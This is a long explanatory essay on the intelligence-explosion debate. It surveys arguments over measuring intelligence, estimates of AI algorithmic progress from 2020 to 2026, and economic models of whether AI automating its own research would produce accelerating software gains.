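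Chollet's better argument was that a brain needs a suitable environment. He noted that children who grow up without human contact do not acquire language, though he admitted that evidence on such children is scarce. He also noted that a clever person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concluded that much of human ability is in books, tools and institutions rather than in brains. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had no reason to build brains that could develop without other people, because children nearly always grow up among them. Even if a machine needs some experience, it may not need much, or take long to acquire it. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how much experience a machine would need.

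*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) offers useful terms for Chollet's distinction between brains and tools. It uses "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would solve the world's great problems, and they generally don't. Yudkowsky answered that people differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from chimpanzees, and that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket did not show that people would fail too. Chollet's argument has the same limitation as g, because variation within one species doesn't measure how far another kind of mind might lie outside that species' range.

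His evidence that one system can surpass the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation was AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 taught itself the board game Go in three days and far surpassed every human player. But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the program had the exact rules and could generate as many accurate practice games as it needed. A program cannot generate accurate medical trial results in the same way.

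### Intelligence as efficient learning

Two years later Chollet proposed a measure of his own. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out several technical terms, a system's score on one task is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is a weighted average of such scores over the chosen tasks. If two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the program that needed only 10 is far more intelligent. Chollet's reason for dividing by knowledge and experience was that developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough data or enough built-in rules. The paper also introduced the visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI.

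AlphaGo Zero shows how far skill and efficiency can differ. It played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. At an hour a game, a person would need about 560 years of nonstop play to match that. The program was far above human level in skill, but whether it passed human level in efficiency depends on how experience is counted. It was far less efficient than people if experience is counted in games, and far more efficient than any person if it is counted in days.

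Chollet did not claim a universal scale. He tied intelligence to a range of tasks, and argued that researchers should compare general AI with people and give it similar starting knowledge. The weights in the average are also a matter of choice. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, says Chollet's definition descends from Legg and Hutter's and finds both highly subjective, because a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which it is judged. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

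Efficient learning matters a lot for work nobody has done before, because there is little data to learn from. For ordinary jobs, an employer may not care whether a machine needed a thousand times more practice than a person, as long as the training is already done and copies are cheap. So AGI, meaning machines that can do the full range of human cognitive work, could arrive while machines still learn much less efficiently than people.

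### An explosion without intelligence

In a 2010 paper, Chalmers had already made a version of the explosion argument that doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. He defined a self-amplifying capacity, G, as one whose increase always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Programming skill might be an example, if better programmers can build systems that are better programmers still. G can then keep growing whether or not general intelligence exists.

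The argument's second condition is that some other capacity H, such as the ability to do science, must rise along with G. Otherwise, growth in G matters only to people who care about G for its own sake. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better at programming (G) than the last, and each such gain makes them 1% better at science (H). After 49 generations, they would be over 100 times better at programming, an explosion in G, but only about 63% better at science.

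This version improves on the proportionality thesis because it doesn't require one scale for all mental abilities. It still needs a scale for G, since a proportionate increase in programming skill must be an increase of some amount. A narrow ability is easier to measure than intelligence. Programming skill, for instance, could be measured by how long a fixed set of jobs takes, but the result would also depend on which jobs were chosen. This version also has the same gap as the original argument, since Chalmers didn't show that any real capacity amplifies itself enough.

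### Three abilities and their average

An average can hide differences between abilities. Suppose a machine begins 4 doublings below human level in recall, and 10 doublings below it in both programming and laboratory work. Its recall and programming double every year, and its laboratory work every four years. The table gives its distance from human level in doublings, with negative numbers for abilities below that level.

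| Year | Recall | Programming | Laboratory work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −10 | −10 | −8 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| 40 | 36 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The machine passes people at recall after 4 years, at programming after 10 and at laboratory work after 40. Its average passes human level after about 11 years, when its laboratory work is still below human level by a factor of about 160. A chart of the average would then show human-level AI, and a laboratory that relied on the chart would greatly overestimate how well the machine could do laboratory work.

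The crossing date depends on how the average is calculated, even for the same machine. If the abilities themselves are averaged instead of the doublings, the machine's huge lead in recall makes up for everything else, and the crossing comes after about 5.6 years, before the machine can program as well as a person. If the doublings are averaged with 80% of the weight on laboratory work, the crossing comes after 23.5 years.

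We can, however, say when the machine will be able to do a particular job. It can do a job that needs only recall and programming after 10 years, and a job that needs all three abilities after 40, unless a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortage in another. Sometimes it can, as when chess programs made up for poor judgement by examining enormous numbers of moves. But a chemist cannot recall the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

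The abilities may also affect one another. If the machine's programming becomes good enough after 10 years to make its laboratory skills double every year as well, it needs only another 7.5 years to match people there, so the last crossing comes at 17.5 years instead of 40. Chalmers's argument depends on this kind of connection between G and H. If slow robots hold back the laboratory work, better programming may help very little, and the last crossing may still come at 40 years.

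### Comparisons that need no single scale

Even if intelligence is not one quantity, a machine that is at least as good as people at every ability, and better at some, is more capable than they are however anyone weights the abilities. Bennett uses this kind of comparison, known as dominance, in his definition, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and more. If each of two systems can do something the other can't, dominance ranks neither above the other.

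One agent can dominate another only over a limited list of abilities. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, however foolish the other is. For any agent, they could construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes the alternative. Nobody needs an AGI system to succeed in such environments, so a reasonable list would contain the cognitive work that people actually do. Somebody has to choose this list, and it is centred on humans, but it leaves out remembering thousands of acorns, so Kelly's squirrel is no obstacle.

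The other surviving claim is that a machine can have enough of the abilities a particular task requires. Yudkowsky made this point by observing that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he told anyone who disliked the phrase "intelligence gap" to call it what they liked. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond similarly to the objection that intelligence is only a messy collection of tricks for particular tasks, arguing that a machine that had mastered those tricks would still be dangerous.

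*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes what AI progress might look like if intelligence has no single scale. On its account, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and reducing it to any one number is arbitrary. AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. Even where they show superhuman insight, they may make surprising errors that few people would make. Such a system could do a great deal of valuable work for years without dominating people.

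The crossing-lines argument therefore doesn't need a single line for intelligence, but without one it has to hold for every ability on the list. Software may adapt quickly in general and still hit a ceiling in one ability. If AGI requires 20 abilities, and each independently has a 95% chance of reaching human level, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. The chance is higher if the abilities depend on the same methods, because they would then probably succeed or fail together, but one ability that stays below human level is enough to prevent dominance. An intelligence explosion requires fewer abilities, only those that AI research uses.

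## How fast AI software has been measured to improve, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress without a scale of general intelligence by choosing a test, fixing a score on it and finding how much less computation newer methods need to reach that score. If a method from 2022 needed 900 units of computation and one from 2024 needs 100, efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. A developer who still uses 900 units with the 2024 method gets results that would have needed 8,100 units with the 2022 method. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this as a rise in "effective compute", the computation actually used multiplied by the efficiency gain.

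### From image recognition to language

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much computation it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a 2012 image recognition contest. By 2019, it took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's Law at its original pace would have improved hardware 11-fold over the same seven years.

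The measured rate of improvement depends on the target score chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so newer methods look only slightly better. Old methods might need an astronomical amount of computation to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic.

Tests of language models tend to become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models of different ages. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted a statistical model to data from hundreds of language models. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023.

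The 2024 paper's model assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) compared the model's estimate of the benefit of extra training data with results from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed. The model seemed to underestimate that benefit, and therefore to overstate the growth rate of efficiency by a factor of about nine. If that is right, efficiency improved by only about 13% a year. The Epoch AI review, whose writer had worked on the 2024 paper, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

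### Six times a year or sixty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with short-lived tests by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related a model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method, and only three such families, all made by Meta, had enough data.

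| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold |

A modest change in k changes the answer a lot because k divides the exponent. The full range was from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

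In the same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method and put progress at 16-fold to about 60-fold a year. For each score on an index of ten tests, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any before them. The median of the lines gave the lower figure and a weighted average gave the higher one. The lines in the full post are unstable, with one implying that the computation needed for a score fell 2-fold a year and another implying nearly 30,000-fold.

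The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce, with less computation, an ability that someone has already reached. Ho and colleagues' main estimate concerns how much better methods help the most capable models. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, which had to exist before it could be distilled.

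MIRI's figure also includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They need less training for a given score but more computation for every answer, and MIRI counted only the training. The figure also overstates later models' progress when the first model to reach a score used computation inefficiently. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated computation, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model explained most of the result, but without them the median was still 16-fold and the average 44-fold. The critic withdrew that claim but still held that the method overstates catch-up, partly because newer developers may prepare their models for the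 tests.

When Ho and colleagues tried the direct method, they got a median of about 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold, but they trusted this result less than their main estimate. The Epoch AI review gives its writer's personal guess, which is also about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Agreement between published figures can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of about three or four times a year, but some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it.

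A reasonable summary is that software for large language models has improved severalfold a year, but the measurements don't support a more precise figure. This imprecision matters for the dispute over an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether software alone could drive an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined.

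### Gains that need large computers

All these estimates treat software and hardware as separate factors that multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by trying to reproduce the gains from individual improvements. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved parts with older ones, and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for only a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, whereas the 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so some of those effects evidently overlapped.

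They then trained models of several sizes and found that one improvement became more valuable with scale. This was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. At an easy target the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. They extended the trend to about 10²² operations, roughly what a notable model (though not the very largest) used in 2023, and got this total:

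352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors depend on scale. They account for 88% of the total gain when it is divided logarithmically, the natural method for gains that multiply. A developer who had stayed with small models would have gained about 20-fold from algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's Law.

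This also means that measured progress can continue after invention has stopped. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of modern Transformer on ever larger computers. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same. Measuring against the LSTM would therefore show exponential algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

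The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and the total assumes that the trend holds for another five orders of magnitude. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues had looked for such effects in their data and found them negligible. Even if the extrapolation is right, the total is still a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 it was meant to explain.

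A study of finished models also found that computation matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Techniques shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the computation used for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and scale explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Software made its largest difference below the frontier, where the computation major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. The crossing-lines argument depends on machines gaining abilities they have never had, but in this study better software mostly reduced the computation needed for existing abilities.

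Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates imply a larger role for software. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimated that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with training computation held fixed. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 would put software's share between about a fifth and nine-tenths. Their data also cover more of 2025, when reasoning models set the records. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if scale accounts for nearly all the progress.

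If gains do depend on scale, a shortage of computers could limit how much new ideas improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training computation to use them. Suppose there are 100 units of computation and the algorithms can use only 50. Doubling the quality of the algorithms would double ability, but doubling it again would add nothing without more computation.

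Researchers also need computers to find new methods. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because they came from trial and error, even though papers later made the process look neater. Small trials can't always replace large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods probably work only at large scale, and a laboratory with small computers would discard them.

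### Software against chips and clusters

Computer clusters improve faster than the chips in them because developers also buy more chips each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives growth rates for chips, spending and the largest training runs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a slightly higher figure for training runs.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
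| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| Software efficiency, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Software efficiency, 2025 estimate | 6-fold | 5 months |
| Software efficiency, catch-up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

By all three estimates, software has improved faster than chips, as the crossing-lines argument assumes. It is unclear whether software has improved faster than clusters, unless the catch-up figures are the right ones to use. However, much of the clusters' growth comes from higher spending. Spending that rises 2.5-fold a year grows almost 100-fold in five years, which no budget can sustain for long. When spending growth slows, training runs will grow more slowly, and software progress will slow too if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.

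### Better data or better learners

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all improvement not explained by increased computation "algorithmic", because much of it comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At the largest amount of computation they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest methods cut it 3.7-fold.

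The two improvements together raised efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, barely faster than chips improved. That is about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. But the models were very small, and Patel and Han warn that such models benefit more than usual from carefully filtered text. They also think the main contribution of new methods was to make very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not show.

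Most of the data gains came from selecting better parts of the same web pages, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a point. Developers can also write or generate new material, which the experiment did not include. Either way, a model that improves because of better training data has not become better at learning.

### New versions and individual learners

"Adaptation" can mean that each new version of a system is better than the last, or that a single system learns from experience. These meanings have different counterparts in biology.

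| What researchers measure | Nearest biological comparison | Which is faster or more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the computation needed to train to a given score | Later generations needing a shorter upbringing | AI, by a very wide margin |
| Amount of experience needed to learn a skill | One person or animal learning | Usually people |
| Learning after release | An adult adapting to a new job | Usually people |

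Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore support the claim that software improves far faster than natural selection changes brains, even at the 13% a year that Whitfill's correction implies. But none of them shows that machines learn faster than people.

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It can use the current conversation, and the surrounding software can store notes for later, but the model itself doesn't learn from a week of work as a new employee would. The developer can add a missing skill to the next version and copy it to every user at once, which no employee can do, but somebody first has to notice the gap and train for it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for using a web browser or making financial models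 in Excel. He argues that a system able to learn as people do would not need them.

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, on the order of 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which learns about far more subjects than any child and has no eyes or hands to learn with. Games allow a fairer comparison. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, compares professional StarCraft II players with AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the same game. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is over 2,500 times as long as the 23 years of practice that even a professional who had played for two-thirds of every day from birth to age 35 would have had. The essay adds that only the human players could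 study their opponents between matches.

By June 2026 Patel still saw no clear sign of progress on this problem. In *The sample efficiency black hole* he wrote that developers seemed mainly to have widened and improved the data. A reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the gap but says that it measures "the wrong loop", meaning training rather than how the trained model handles a new problem. A trained model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its instructions, which would seem impossible judging by training alone. If people's inherited brain structure counts as the product of an earlier and much longer evolutionary search, this fast learning is arguably the fairer comparison with human learning. But what the model learns this way is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless something stores it.

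Experiments suggest that neither weakness is permanent. In September 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could learn from a small body of text with unlimited computation. They trained larger models, limited how closely each model fitted the text, and combined several models. This matched the standard method's results with about a fifth of the data. That is progress, but it takes extra computation and closes only a small part of a 100,000-fold gap.

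The main obstacle to learning after release is that new training tends to damage old knowledge. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then retested it on older questions. Updating all of its weights cut its score on those questions by 89%. When they updated only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. Losing 11% with every update would still soon become a serious problem, but the result shows that severe forgetting is not inherent in neural networks.

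Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI learns inefficiently and would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The delay should vary with the work, since a system can practise fixing software bugs thousands of times in parallel but has to wait years for the results of some medical trials.

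## Models of AI improving its own software, 2023 to 2026

People did most of the research behind the software gains measured so far. To work out what might happen if AI systems did it instead, economists use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe growth through new ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to software.

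### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a fixed amount of computation can do, and let E be research effort. Then

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as software improves. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

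Suppose AI systems take over all the research while the stock of computers, c, stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so E = cA. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The returns parameter r is λ/β. Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

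If λ = 1 and r = 1.25, then β is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency needs 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last (1.74/2 = 0.87). If r is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25 and each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last, which takes the doubled workforce about 19% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

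| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First ten doublings together | Twentieth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 13% less | 5.8 years | 26 days |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% more | 24.6 years | 27 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the one that ends in an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

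At r = 1.25, an infinite number of doublings would take about 7.7 years in total, after which efficiency would be infinite. Physical limits would end the process before then, since r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given computer can run. A fixed delay in each round would also keep growth finite, as it did in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, though Ord notes that growth could still be faster than exponential.

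### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of AI research by AI in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He assumed that some amount of effective compute would be enough to train a system that can do any cognitive task, and that systems trained with less could do a smaller share of those tasks. In the model, as AI improves, it takes over more of the work of improving software and chips, and investors spend more on both. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

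The model assumes that enough computation produces AGI, so it is not evidence that AGI will arrive. It estimates only how long the final stage of progress toward AGI would take. Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the earlier model combined several causes of acceleration, including hardware research, rising spending and partial automation, while their later model concentrates on software and how far it can improve before reaching its limits. The 2023 report had already suggested that software progress could accelerate without new chips, which Davidson then called a "software-only singularity".

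### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from AI systems that can do every task in AI R&D. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run many copies. The computers used to train the best systems of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months. Whether progress would keep accelerating after that jump depends on r, and most of their evidence about r comes from Epoch AI.

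| Field | What improved | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Strength for a given amount of computation | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Speed of solvers | Publishing researchers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computation needed for training | Publishing researchers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task | Publishing researchers | 1.6 |
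| Boolean satisfiability | Speed of solvers | Publishing researchers | 3.5 |

Chess has by far the best data, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, estimate the gain from each innovation and keep a record of their tests. Epoch AI estimates r for chess at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value above 1 is possible but not likely. For the other fields, it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors, and its range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The equation also needs the efficiency with which AI systems run, but the image recognition figure measures efficiency in training and the reinforcement learning figure measures efficiency in learning from practice. Still, the estimates for software are much higher than Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole.

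Eth and Davidson then used their judgement to raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements that add to better training, such as better scaffolds, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. That gave a range of about 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computers for experiments, which a software-only explosion would lack. They concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware was at least fairly likely. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle, and the final range is consistent with either an explosion or no explosion.

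Because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, r is too. When software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If software efficiency also triples each year, r is 1. If it rises sixfold, r is about 1.6, and if it rises tenfold, about 2.1. If it grows 13% a year, as Whitfill's correction implies, r is about 0.1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models each range from below 1 to above 1, and they thought the available measures of effort and progress were poor.

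### Fast adaptation and high returns

How fast people or machines can change software affects θ, but θ doesn't affect whether r is above 1. Fast adaptation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accelerating growth. Hardware changes slowly, yet Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although he and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high. Stockfish's developers test changes every day, but r for their program is probably below 1.

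Suppose two technologies are each improved entirely by their own machines. The first takes a month to double at first and has an r of 0.8. The second takes ten years to double at first and has an r of 1.25. The first stays ahead for about 76 years, by which time each has doubled about 30 times. The first technology's next doubling will then take about fifteen years, while the second's will take about two months and the one after that even less.

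Whether rapid progress is evidence of a high r depends on how fast research effort grew. A field that improves threefold a year with a constant number of researchers has much better returns than one that must triple its researchers every year to improve as fast.

In one of Eth and Davidson's examples of rapid change without an explosion, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in about 300 days. They compare this very roughly with the current yearly gain of the best AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined, but the gain in their example would come when AI could already do all AI research.

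### Replacing experiments with thought

The basic equation counts only thinking as research effort. AI researchers also need to run experiments on computers, and the number of computers is fixed in this scenario. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table uses a standard formula that gives thinking and experimental computation equal weight. Each starts at 1, and only thinking increases.

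| σ | Research effort if thinking rises 100-fold | Research effort if thinking rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is above 1, effort eventually rises almost in proportion to thinking, and the original condition on r still applies. When σ equals 1, effort in this example rises only with the square root of thinking, so r would have to exceed 2. When σ is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling however much thinking increases. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which seems implausible.

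Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. If better algorithms let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size on the computers they already have. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger size, which is easier than finding out whether a new method will work at that size.

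Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. If computation becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute computation for researchers should buy much more computation per researcher. Their baseline model found that computation and thinking are strong substitutes, which would favor an explosion. Their alternative model put σ at about 0 because it accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

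Some invented numbers show how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes 10 times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by using 400 times as much of it per researcher. This implies a σ of about 2.6. Now suppose that only experiments on the largest models are useful, and that those models have also grown 400-fold. The company runs the same number of useful experiments per researcher as before, although each costs 40 times as much relative to salaries. Because the number stayed the same despite the higher price, σ is 0.

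Neither result is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computation and wages. The truth may also lie between the two models, with small experiments enough for some discoveries but not others. Whitfill later commented that σ might fall during an explosion, so that growth accelerates for a while and then slows down.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months of continuous computation to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. This could keep the loop accelerating, but each model would improve less than if the whole gain went into its ability.

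### The strength of the loop in 2026

The condition that r exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still did part of it. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that the gain from partial automation depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research overall. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster and people do the other 20% at the old speed, research goes 4.8 times faster. Making the AI 1,000 times faster raises this only to 5 times, but extending it to 90% of the work at 100 times the old speed raises it to 9.2 times.

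Cheaper copies of the same AI are therefore a poor substitute for AI that can do more kinds of work. Tadepalli's model reflects this by giving better technology two separate effects. Better technology increases the research that a unit of computation can do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so it shows when AI can replace human thinking but not whether an intelligence explosion would still happen despite those shortages.

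*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, estimates the strength of the loop directly. Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and in a note for METR (2026) they explain that they want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

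return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each doubling of computation has added about 4.5 points on the index, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency does the same. For growth to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

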